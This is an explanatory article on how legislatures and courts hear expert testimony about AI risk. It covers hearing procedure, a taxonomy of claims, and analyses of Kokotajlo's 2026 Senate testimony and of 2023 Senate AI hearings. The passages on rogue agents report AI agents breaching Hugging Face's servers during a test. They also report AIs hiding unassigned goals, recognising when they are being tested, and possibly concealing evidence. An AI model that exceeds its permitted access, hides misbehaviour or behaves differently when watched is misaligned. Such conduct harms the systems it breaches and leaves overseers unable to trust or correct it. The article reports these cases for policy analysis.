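# Expert testimony on AI risk before legislatures and courts

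## How legislatures and courts choose and hear experts

Expert testimony on AI risk is the evidence that scientists, engineers and former employees of AI companies give to legislatures and courts about the harm AI systems may do. These harms range from injuries among chatbot users today to human extinction. Much of the recent testimony concerns misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend) and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop an AI system).

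Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark thinks the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI is probably a lot higher than 20 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, regard the fear of extinction as misplaced. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Nobody can settle the matter by counting past cases, so lawmakers and judges have to decide whom to listen to, and the procedure of the hearing or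 trial determines much of that choice in advance.

Lawyers distinguish fact witnesses from expert witnesses. A fact witness reports events that he or she took part in or saw. For example, a former employee might describe what managers said about a safety test. An expert witness appears because of specialist knowledge and may also give opinions, including opinions about things the witness never saw. Courts enforce this distinction, but legislatures mostly ignore it, and in AI hearings the same person often testifies in both roles in one sitting.

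### A witness before Congress

Witnesses testify before congressional committees only by invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a formal letter with the subject, the date and any limit on speaking time. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that a committee may invite only people who hold a particular point of view. The committee also sets the order of witnesses, so it can place one witness to answer another, or a celebrity to attract press attention.

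The majority party holds the chair, which gives it most of this power. The minority's one formal protection, in both chambers, is the right to at least one day with its own witnesses if a majority of its members ask the chair before the hearing ends (the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee). Minority members rarely use this right. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls the House rule a "backstop" because in most hearings the two sides negotiate and the majority invites the minority's witnesses anyway. Even when the minority uses the rule, the chair sets the date and decides whether the witnesses testify singly or in panels, and the committee alone judges what testimony is pertinent.

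*Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026) documents a Senate subcommittee hearing held on September 30, 2026. The hearing had a common format, a single panel of four witnesses, each with a downloadable written statement. Chris Painter came from METR and Marius Hobbhahn from Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI models for dangerous behavior. The other witnesses were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos.

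Witnesses make most of their argument in a written statement. The oral testimony that people later watch on video is only a summary, by custom about five minutes long. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), Senate rules require the statement at least a day before the witness speaks. Individual committees usually want it 24 to 72 hours ahead and seldom limit its length. House committees work in much the same way. They should post the statement 24 hours before the witness appears, where practicable, and witnesses from outside government must attach a curriculum vitae and disclose certain public and foreign money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

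Members then question the witnesses. The House guarantees every committee member who wants it five minutes with each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. The Senate has no general limit, though several of its committees have also adopted five minutes. Members commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. Staff often draft the questions. These practices split the questioning into short segments led by different members. A senator who wants to know how a witness arrived at a probability of catastrophe may get one vague answer before time runs out, and the next senator may ask about data centers instead.

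The written record can restore some of what is lost in a hearing. Senators often send witnesses written questions afterward, and the committee can print the replies in the record, along with letters from people who never appeared. For a disputed technical point, these replies are probably a better source than the answers given at the hearing, since the witness has had time to check them. The Senate must also post a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days.

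Most witnesses at legislative hearings do not swear an oath. Any senator may administer one, but committees tend to reserve it for investigations and confirmations. A sworn witness who knowingly lies to a committee commits a felony, although a perjury conviction requires that a quorum of the committee was present at the time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* traces this requirement to a 1949 Supreme Court decision. A separate federal statute punishes knowingly false statements in committee investigations and reviews, even if the witness is not under oath. Both laws are hard to apply to forecasts, because a witness who sincerely tells senators that AI will probably end in disaster has not lied, even if the disaster never comes.

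Committees can also compel attendance by subpoena, a legal order to appear. They seldom need to, because most people see an invitation as a chance to publicize their views. AI companies were less eager to attend a New York City Council hearing on October 5, 2026, where witnesses testified under oath. Council Speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, as Ya Libnan reported in *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena. Menin concluded that none of the four companies that attended could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening".

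At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, called the industry's approach "extremely reckless" and said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Coxon could describe the two companies' conduct as a fact witness, but the prediction is expert opinion. Nobody at a council hearing has to rule on whether working at AI companies qualifies a person to give that opinion.

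### Whom committees invite

The best evidence on how Congress uses its freedom to choose comes from three political scientists. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings of House, Senate and joint committees between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the affiliations into 18 types, of which these were the largest:

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
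|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |

Independent researchers made up about one witness in twelve. Their share has risen slowly over the decades, but only about a fifth as many people testify now as in the late 1970s, when the House heard 29,665 witnesses in a single two-year term.

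Ban and colleagues also compared how much "analytical information" different witnesses provide, meaning falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion, as opposed to anecdote or personal experience. They counted certain keywords in House transcripts from the 105th to the 114th Congress (1997 to 2016). Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. The gap was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. A keyword count also measures only vocabulary, so it can't distinguish sound analysis from bad analysis delivered confidently, which is the distinction a committee hearing testimony on AI risk would most want to make.

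Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had no bill attached. Committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporations when there was no bill. When there was one, they turned to labor unions, trade associations and membership groups, and the panels became larger and more varied. The researchers think a committee is freer to learn before its chair has taken a position, but once it has a bill to defend, it wants to know who will support the bill and what the political risks are. If they are right, a scientist with an awkward finding has a better chance of being invited early on.

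Party control also affects who testifies. When the president and the House majority came from different parties, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, from an average of 9.3 percent. The drop in officials occurred almost entirely on issues the president had made a priority. An outside academic may therefore be invited partly because the majority wants to avoid hearing from the other party's administration.

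Their last test concerned Congress's own capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency inside Congress, advised committees on science and technology until 1995, when the new Republican majority cut off its funding. In the two House committees that had relied on the office most, the share of witnesses from research organizations then fell by at least 24 percent relative to other committees, even though they might have been expected to call more outside scientists to replace it. The suggested reason is that committees need expertise to find experts, and the office's staff had helped them work out whom to ask. Two committees are weak evidence for a general rule, and the same reform cut committee staff across the House, but the explanation is plausible and relevant to a field as technical as AI.

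In *Hearings on the Hill*, the book that grew out of this work, Ban, Park and You report that testimony also becomes less analytical as a committee grows more polarized, and more analytical when more members attend and speak. They still see value in hearings. For example, they describe a Senate session on AI in September 2023 at which Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that he could tie proposals in his legislative framework to specific comments from earlier testimony. Their data stop in 2018, before METR or Apollo Research existed, so they cover the hearing process that AI experts now go through but not those experts themselves.

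### Open calls and closed briefings

Committees elsewhere take evidence from a wider range of people. A select committee of the British House of Commons usually starts an inquiry by publishing its terms of reference and a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. The committee normally publishes the submissions it accepts, so an expert whom no politician has thought of can still get an argument into the record. It then chooses a much smaller group to question in person, often using the written evidence as a guide, and most written submissions go unchallenged. Select committees can summon witnesses and put them on oath but rarely do either. After the inquiry, the committee publishes a report, to which the government is expected to reply.

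A private briefing is at the other extreme. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a pause in AI development, invited senators to an hour with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents during a test that July. In his letter, which Curi (2026) described in *Scoop* a week before the briefing, Sanders promised a discussion of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". That wording stated a conclusion in advance, and the choice of speakers fit it. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) pointed out that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program.

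Sanders invited both parties. Nearly everyone who came was a Democrat, and the only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). The event was a briefing, not a hearing, so it had no oath and no official record, HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) noted. The public knows about it from what participants chose to tell reporters in the corridor, such as Hinton's remark that Congress had perhaps a year to put safeguards in place. By contrast, a House committee must vote in public to close a formal hearing, on grounds such as national security, and a Senate committee must keep a transcript or recording even of a closed meeting unless a majority votes otherwise.

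The Next Web suggested that privacy removes some of the pressure to perform for the cameras. That seems right as far as it goes, although the article drew a contrast with the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, which were also closed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, use the same nine forums as a warning. They argue that technology executives had the senators' attention while neither the press nor the public could assess the claims being made. They also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of the AI bills that followed, which is harder to show because plenty of bills die after public hearings. Their point about checking claims is stronger. If an expert misstates a test result in public, rivals will probably correct it the same day, but in a private room only the people present can object, and in September 2026 the companies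 that build the systems had no speaker there.

### An expert in court

In a US federal civil case, each side chooses and hires its own experts. No lawyer will put forward an expert whose opinion hurts the client, so the judge or jury hears from experts picked because their opinions help one side. A judge may also appoint a neutral expert, but few do.

The hired expert first writes a report. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires it to contain every opinion the expert will give, the reasons for each, and the facts or data the expert considered. It must also list the expert's qualifications, recent publications, earlier testimony and pay. The other side can hire someone to rebut the report. Opposing lawyers then question the expert under oath before the trial, in a deposition recorded by a stenographer or on camera. The standard limit for a deposition is one day of seven hours,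 whereas each member of a House committee has five minutes to question a witness.

After the deposition, the opposing side may ask the judge to exclude some or all of the testimony. The judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the *Daubert* standard, which concern whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear. If the judge allows the testimony, the expert answers friendly questions from the side that hired them and is then cross-examined. The cross-examiner can ask leading questions, stay on one weak assumption for an hour if the judge permits, and read out any sentence from the report or deposition that conflicts with the expert's testimony. The judge will usually bar opinions that were not in the report. In a legislative hearing, by contrast, a senator can ask a computer scientist about unemployment or China, and the scientist is free to answer.

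Fact witnesses face a simpler process than experts. They don't write an expert report, but they may testify only about what they know personally, with limited room for opinion. A former employee of an AI company could tell a jury what happened at a meeting. That person would have to qualify as an expert, and meet the other requirements for experts, before telling the jury how likely the company's next model is to escape control.

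People outside a case can also submit an amicus brief (from *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court"), in which they ask the court to consider an argument or some background. Most amicus briefs are filed in appeals, but in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the trial court in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's suit against the company, to accept a brief opposing its plan to restructure. An amicus doesn't swear an oath or face cross-examination, so the brief is the part of a court case most like testimony to a legislature. A jury can't weigh the brief as evidence, because it is argument.

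### Rules of evidence

Detailed rules govern how courts find facts, but outside impeachments, hardly any rules exist to promote truth in congressional hearings, according to De Coux (2008) in *Does Congress Find Facts or Construct Them*. The paper illustrates this with an exchange from 1987, when Oliver North, a Marine officer and White House aide, testified to Congress about secret arms sales to Iran. His lawyer, Brendan Sullivan, kept objecting as he would have at a trial, saying that one question assumed facts no one had established and that North had already answered another. Senator Daniel Inouye, who was chairing the hearing, overruled him each time and finally told him to let the witness object. Sullivan replied, "I am not a potted plant." Neither man could cite a rule, because none allowed or forbade objections by a lawyer.

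Courts and legislatures differ most clearly on hearsay, which roughly means repeating what someone said outside court to prove that it is true. Trial judges exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The rule does not apply to congressional hearings, as Law&Crime explained when Republicans dismissed a witness's testimony to Congress as "literally all hearsay". A former AI researcher can therefore tell a committee that colleagues privately expect a catastrophe. In court, a lawyer would object to the same statement, and the judge would have to rule on the objection before the jury could rely on the statement. A committee also does not have to ask how an expert reached a figure of 20 percent before letting the expert state it.

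There is a decent case for this looseness. A trial decides liability or guilt for something that has already happened, and someone may lose money or liberty as a result. A legislature has to consider harms that may never occur, and if it heard only testimony that a judge would admit, it would hear many warnings too late. De Coux accepts that a hearing is not a trial but still wants Congress to use neutral fact-finders or adopt at least rudimentary standards of evidence, because courts often defer to the factual findings that Congress writes into statutes. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court drew on such findings when it upheld a ban on an abortion procedure, even though it acknowledged that some of them were wrong. Courts could likewise rely on findings in a future AI statute that were based on testimony no judge would have let a jury hear.

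## Five kinds of claim in testimony, and what counts as a shift between them

Most of what experts tell lawmakers about AI risk falls into five kinds of claim, each needing its own kind of support: observation claims, forecasts, consequence arguments, benefit arguments and recommendations. A witness can tell senators in the same sentence that AI agents broke into a company's servers, which is an observation claim, and that AI will probably end in disaster, which is a forecast. Only the first could be settled with evidence available today, such as logs. Nobody at a hearing separates the two, so listeners have to do it themselves.

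### What would support or refute each kind

An observation claim is a statement about something that has happened or been measured. Logs, test results, internal documents and other witnesses can support or refute it. For example, if a witness says that AI now writes almost all the code at a company, the company's records should show whether that is true, provided people agree on what counts as writing code.

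A forecast states what will happen, with or without a probability. Nobody can check it on the day of the hearing, so its support has to come from trends, models and the forecaster's record. A prediction without a probability is wrong if the event doesn't happen by the deadline, but a probability is much harder to refute. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Only a run of forecasts can show whether the events a person rates at 50 percent happen about half the time. Many forecasts about AI are also conditional on companies taking some action, and they can't be tested if the companies never take it.

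In a consequence argument, a witness says that lawmakers should act because an outcome would be so bad, even if experts dispute its probability. An opponent can dispute any of the argument's four premises: that the outcome is possible, that it would be as bad as the witness says, that the proposed action would make it less likely or less severe, and that the action's benefits would justify its drawbacks. Doubt about the probability weakens this argument less than it would a forecast, because the witness has already allowed for it, but a small enough probability would still make the fourth premise false.

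A benefit argument is that lawmakers should allow or promote AI because of the good it will do. It assumes that AI will do that good, that the rule under discussion would prevent or delay it, and that the good outweighs the harm. A successful trial of an AI-designed drug would be evidence of the good. An opponent might reply that the proposed rule doesn't apply to drug design.

A recommendation states what the legislature or court should do. It rests on claims of the other kinds plus a judgment about what matters, so it isn't true or false in the way a measurement is. Critics can accept every fact a witness reports and still reject the recommendation, either because they think the proposal wouldn't work or because they weigh the outcomes differently.

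### Fact, definition, value and policy

Teachers of rhetoric have long sorted disputes in a similar way. Stasis theory goes back to Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek rhetorician of the second century BCE whose book on it is lost. It gave speakers in criminal cases a way to find the point on which the two sides really disagreed, and it had a major role in nearly all the important works on rhetoric until as late as the 19th century, according to *A Modern Theory of Stasis* (2014). Cicero's version has four questions, according to *Introduction to Stasis Theory*: whether something happened or exists (fact), what to call it (definition), whether it was good, bad or excusable (quality, or value), and what to do about it (policy).

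The order of the questions matters because a speaker who loses on one can move to the next. *Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) gives the example of a defendant who concedes the fact of taking a car but disputes the definition, calling it borrowing rather than stealing.

Observation claims and forecasts concern fact, although forecasts fit a little awkwardly in a theory designed for past crimes. Consequence and benefit arguments concern value, and recommendations concern policy. None of the five kinds corresponds to definition, which can cause trouble in AI hearings. For example, when a witness says that AI agents "knew" they were breaking the rules, two senators may agree about everything in the logs and still disagree about whether a program can know anything.

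Fahnestock mainly studied what happens to scientific findings when writers retell them for the public. She compared reports in the journal *Science* with articles on the same work in a popular magazine from the same publisher. In one report, the discoverer of a flesh-eating bee wrote that the bees "appear" to break down meat with a secretion, and that their comings and goings suggested they passed the food to others in the nest. The magazine article omitted both hedges.

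Fahnestock's most serious example is a 1980 paper by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley, who had found far more boys than girls among mathematically gifted seventh graders. They favored the hypothesis that boys had superior mathematical ability but acknowledged that their data fit many other explanations. *Newsweek* printed the hypothesis as their conclusion. *Time* took the difference for granted, asked why it existed, and ended by advising girls to accept it and get help to go on from there. Critics soon challenged the finding itself in *Science*, asking, for instance, whether the SAT measures ability or achievement. She notes that the popular press did not report those rebuttals.

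Fahnestock concludes that any claim addressed to the general public inevitably moves from fact and cause to value and action, because people reading as members of the public don't want to wait for specialists to settle whether an effect is real. "Inevitably" is a strong word for a pattern found in a few pairs of articles that she selected herself, and journalists did most of the retelling. One pair is closer to testimony because it includes a researcher's own statements to a magazine. The researcher, who studied hibernating bears, said that the animals convert waste urea into protein, a claim that appeared nowhere in the research report. The article added that such work might someday help people with kidney disease, and Fahnestock suspects that the interviewer had asked for a practical application. A senator who asks a computer scientist what Congress should do applies similar pressure.

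### What counts as a shift

A shift occurs when someone disputes a factual claim on which a witness has relied, and the witness responds by arguing from consequences, benefits or policy instead of giving evidence for the claim. A witness has not shifted if they present evidence and then recommend a law, or if they admit that the claim was wrong.

A shift is easy to confuse with other changes in what experts say. For example, an expert may write cautiously in a journal and then speak boldly to a committee. To show that this happened, a researcher has to compare the paper and the testimony on the same point, as Fahnestock did with her articles, and check the dates, since the expert may have learned something in between. The change is a shift only if the expert also stops defending a disputed claim.

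A witness may also shift from one kind of claim to another under questioning. For example, a senator might doubt a test result, and the witness might answer that the stakes are too high to wait. This is the clearest kind of shift, and the transcript alone is enough to establish it, because the challenge and the reply appear next to each other.

A whole field's testimony can also change over the years. In December 2023, Bourgon (2023) gave senators a forecast in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, arguing that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. By September 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that senators at the hearing on rogue AI agents used the Hugging Face breach as their central example. If that difference is typical, testimony has moved from forecasts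 toward observation claims. But two events with different witnesses can't establish a trend, and committees may simply have invited different people, without any individual witness having changed their claims.

Experts can legitimately move from fact to policy. Legislators have to decide what to do, often before the facts are settled, and much of what they need from an expert is a discussion of consequences. Consequences are relevant to whether a law is wise, but they can't show whether a factual claim is true. The reference site Fallacy Files uses smoking to explain why. The belief that smoking causes disease does more good than harm because smoking does cause disease, but it would do more harm than good if smoking were harmless. People therefore have to know whether smoking causes disease before they can judge the effects of believing it.

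Listeners often miss the difference. Van Eemeren and Garssen, in *And then you are left holding the baby*, argue that people condemn the fallacy in clear cases but overlook it elsewhere because it resembles legitimate argument about what to do. The two are easy to confuse in testimony on AI risk. "It would be dangerous to assume these models are safe" may be good advice about testing, but it isn't evidence that the models are dangerous.

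Philosophers have proposed a more general test. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explained several fallacies as shifts from one type of dialogue to another. *Between Fallacies and More Fallacies?* (Žagar, 2018) sets out how to judge such a shift by asking what the original conversation was for, whether the new one helps or blocks that purpose, and whether the participants agreed to the change. On this view, an expert called to establish how a breach happened should not turn the session into a campaign for a moratorium, but an expert called to discuss a moratorium may argue for or against it.

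van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, object that Walton's "dialogue type" mixes a description of how people actually talk with a standard for how they ought to argue. Congressional hearings are a good illustration of the problem. One senator may be investigating an incident while the next is debating a bill and a third is speaking mainly to the cameras, so there may be no single purpose by which to judge a witness.

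It is probably easier to ask whether the conclusion still needs the disputed premise. Suppose a witness says that a model has a 20 percent chance of escaping control, a senator asks for the basis of that figure, and the witness replies that companies should report break-ins by their AI agents anyway. That reply is fair because the case for a reporting rule doesn't depend on the 20 percent figure. But if the witness has used the figure to justify a halt to all training, and answers only by describing how terrible human extinction would be, the shift is a fault, because the case for a halt still depends on a probability the witness hasn't defended. The witness could avoid this by giving evidence for the figure, lowering it, or saying openly that even a 1 percent chance would justify a halt. The last reply is a new argument, which the senator can then examine separately.

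### Kokotajlo's five minutes before the Senate

A fifth witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified on September 30, 2026 alongside Painter, Hobbhahn, Ohm and Gaudette. His job at OpenAI had included forecasting the future of AI. He resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), published two days after the hearing, contains the text of his talk, which is short enough to classify in full. The talk has 44 sentences, excluding the thanks, his name and the line announcing his recommendations, and counting each quotation as one sentence.

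| Kind of claim | Sentences | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation claim | 26 | METR had only six days on the premises to investigate |
| Forecast | 11 | There is about a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
| Consequence argument | 3 | Putting AIs in charge of making AIs invites disaster |
| Benefit argument | 1 | Computing power freed from AI research could go to useful products and lower prices |
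| Recommendation | 3 | The US government should intervene |

Well over half of the sentences are observation claims. Three of these concern Kokotajlo's own career, and a few are closer to judgments than reports, such as his view that the science of aligning AI is more like psychology than engineering. Others are easy to check, such as his statement that the "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face numbered about a thousand. Liu reported Painter's figures as roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board and about 700 that took part in the breach. Kokotajlo's number falls between the two, so its accuracy depends on whether an agent that only used the message board counts as part of the attack.

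Several sentences fit two classes. Kokotajlo often described trends. He said, for example, that AIs "are becoming situationally aware", meaning that they increasingly recognize when people are testing them. A claim that a change has already begun is an observation claim, since existing tests could confirm it. His statement that people's ability to notice misalignment was "on track to decrease dramatically" is a forecast, because it extends the trend into the future.

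Forecasts of harm and consequence arguments are harder to separate. A sentence about future harm counts here as a forecast if someone could later check whether it came true. It counts as a consequence argument if it gives no date, probability or definite event and relies on how bad the outcome would be. Kokotajlo's fear that people "may not notice until it is too late" is a consequence argument, because a claim that something "may" happen can't be checked this way. His "recipe for disaster" is another. His statement that "we must grapple with the possibility" of AIs covering up their misbehavior is also a consequence argument, although it sounds like a recommendation, because he didn't ask the senators to do anything in particular.

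The classification of the one benefit argument is also debatable. Kokotajlo said that if companies used a tenth of their computing power for AI research and development, this would slow the race to automate research and free computing power for beneficial products, safety research and lower prices. This counts as a benefit argument because it lists three benefits and only one slowdown. A stricter reader could call all four of these doubtful sentences forecasts, and would then find 15 forecasts and no consequence or benefit arguments. The counts for the rarer kinds depend heavily on such decisions, so anyone comparing witnesses would have to apply the same rule to each.

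### How the forecast carries a recommendation

Kokotajlo made two main recommendations, more transparency from AI companies and less computing power for AI research. The argument for the second can be set out like this:

1. There is about a 50 percent chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.
2. If they do, people will depend on explanations written by AIs to understand what is happening.
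3. AIs sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and hide it, and people are getting worse at noticing.
4. An automated research process could therefore go badly wrong before anyone realized.
5. Cutting the share of computing power spent on AI research and development from about half to something like a tenth would slow the race.
6. The government should therefore intervene to redirect that computing power.

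Only the forecast has a date, and the date makes the intervention urgent. If Kokotajlo had said 2060, the senators could reasonably have put off the decision about computing power. They might still have wanted transparency at once, because his case for it rests mainly on past events. He said there had been several rogue swarms and that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of the incidents.

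Kokotajlo called the 50 percent a personal guess and gave no evidence for it in his spoken statement, but he had published the modeling behind it. The forecast concerned a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. He therefore gave the senators the same forecast he had published, and he kept the hedges that Fahnestock would have expected to disappear.

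His forecasts combine data with judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, explains why he moved his median date for the automation of coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements by METR suggested that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, faster than he had thought. He also cut the task length he believed AI would need to master from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him. Other researchers can check the doubling time, but the cut in required task length depends on his judgment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, says it is unclear what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. It adds estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and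 on AI companies' revenue.

The project's forecasts have erred in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4 percent chance by then. All of the forecasters now thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By Kokotajlo's own account, the number in his testimony was out of date six weeks after the hearing.

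Other people with inside knowledge give similar dates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) thought that full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years, and noted OpenAI's prediction that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. The part of Kokotajlo's argument that follows the forecast is probably weaker. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that evidence supports rapid progress toward automated AI research, but find it less clear how far this would accelerate AI capabilities or create severe risks. They would first define thresholds of danger, then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research only if AI crossed one. They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm.

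Kokotajlo briefly defended the disputed step. He argued that AIs can increasingly tell when people are testing them, that their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and that their hacking skills could help them hide evidence. So his move from forecast to policy is not a fault by the test above. It would have been one if a senator had asked for the basis of the 50 percent figure and he had answered only that a disaster would be irreversible, because his case for acting now on computing power depends on the date.

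Kokotajlo's use of another expert is more open to criticism. He twice quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, on people's growing dependence on AI and on models that seem aligned when they are not, and then urged the government to make companies "pace the frontier". The quotations come from Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, where Selsam also wrote that merely pacing the frontier more carefully would not adequately limit the long-term risk. Kokotajlo left that out, so a senator could easily have assumed that Selsam thought pacing the frontier was enough.

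Kokotajlo's recommendations also differ between audiences. In November he and his colleagues wrote that the ideal would be an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The new forecast explains some of that urgency, but *AI 2040*, the plan they linked to for such an agreement, had already come out by August. In his spoken statement to the Senate he asked for two "immediate" steps and mentioned neither a pause nor a treaty. It is ordinary politics to ask a subcommittee for less than one wants, but senators who heard only his five-minute statement would have underestimated how much he thought was necessary.

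## What studies of AI hearings have found

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six hearings called "Oversight of AI", which a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, for about 15 hours in all. Rachel Leach concludes that shared beliefs about AI's future took the place of evidence that someone could contest. If she is right, witnesses at these hearings seldom needed to shift from a disputed fact to an argument about benefits, because hardly anyone disputed the facts.

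### The hearing of May 2023

The series began on May 16, 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, opened by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. Three witnesses then took an oath, as is the Judiciary Committee's custom: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI.

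All three witnesses asked for regulation. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. But the witnesses wanted different things, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability. Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Marcus proposed a cabinet-level agency and said that independent scientists should be able to examine AI systems before companies release them widely.

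They also disagreed about the facts. Altman said that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks", while Marcus said nobody yet knew whether AI's benefits would outweigh its risks. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and doubted that it was unemployment. Only then did Altman say that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong".

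### Three shared understandings

Leach began with a table of the witnesses and their affiliations. She then marked passages of testimony, most about three lines long, and grouped them into themes, analyzing whole statements instead of counting words. While coding, she wrote memos on what shared understandings of AI arise in these hearings.

Leach drew on two theorists. Steven Lukes argued that people can exercise power by shaping what others believe their interests to be. Langdon Winner argued that general beliefs about progress can keep people from examining who gains and who loses from a new technology. His example was a mechanical tomato harvester that the University of California developed. After an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared, many people dismissed the farm workers' objections as hostility to technology. Leach therefore looked for beliefs that depended on a vision of progress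 or on the industry's idea of the public interest, and found three that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up.

| Shared understanding | A witness | A senator |
|---|---|---|
| AI has tremendous potential benefits | William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA expected AI to revolutionize fields from health care to climate | Cory Booker called the present the best time to be alive, because of technology |
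| AI is inevitable | Dally said the AI genie was already out of the bottle | Blumenthal did not think a pause in AI development would happen |
| AI nationalism: American companies build AI that promotes American values and interests | Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven approach | Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens open markets, open societies and democracy |

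Each belief supports light regulation. If the benefits are enormous, present harms seem acceptable. If nobody can stop AI, a law that tries to limit it is wasted effort, and if free markets are the American way, strict rules seem un-American. Leach argues that because all three depend on claims about the future, they draw attention away from harms that people can already document, such as discrimination, energy use and automated scams against older people.

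She also finds a contradiction in how industry witnesses described AI, as unstoppable yet so fragile that regulation would stall it. The criticism is fair for anyone who makes both claims about AI in general. But a company could consistently believe that AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, and that strict American rules would only affect where.

### How claims lose their qualifications

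Leach's most useful observation for judging testimony is that senators repeated industry witnesses' hopes but dropped the uncertainty. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI was working on tools that could one day help with problems like climate change and curing cancer, but immediately added that its current systems couldn't yet do these things. At the second hearing, in July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and developing technology to help stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

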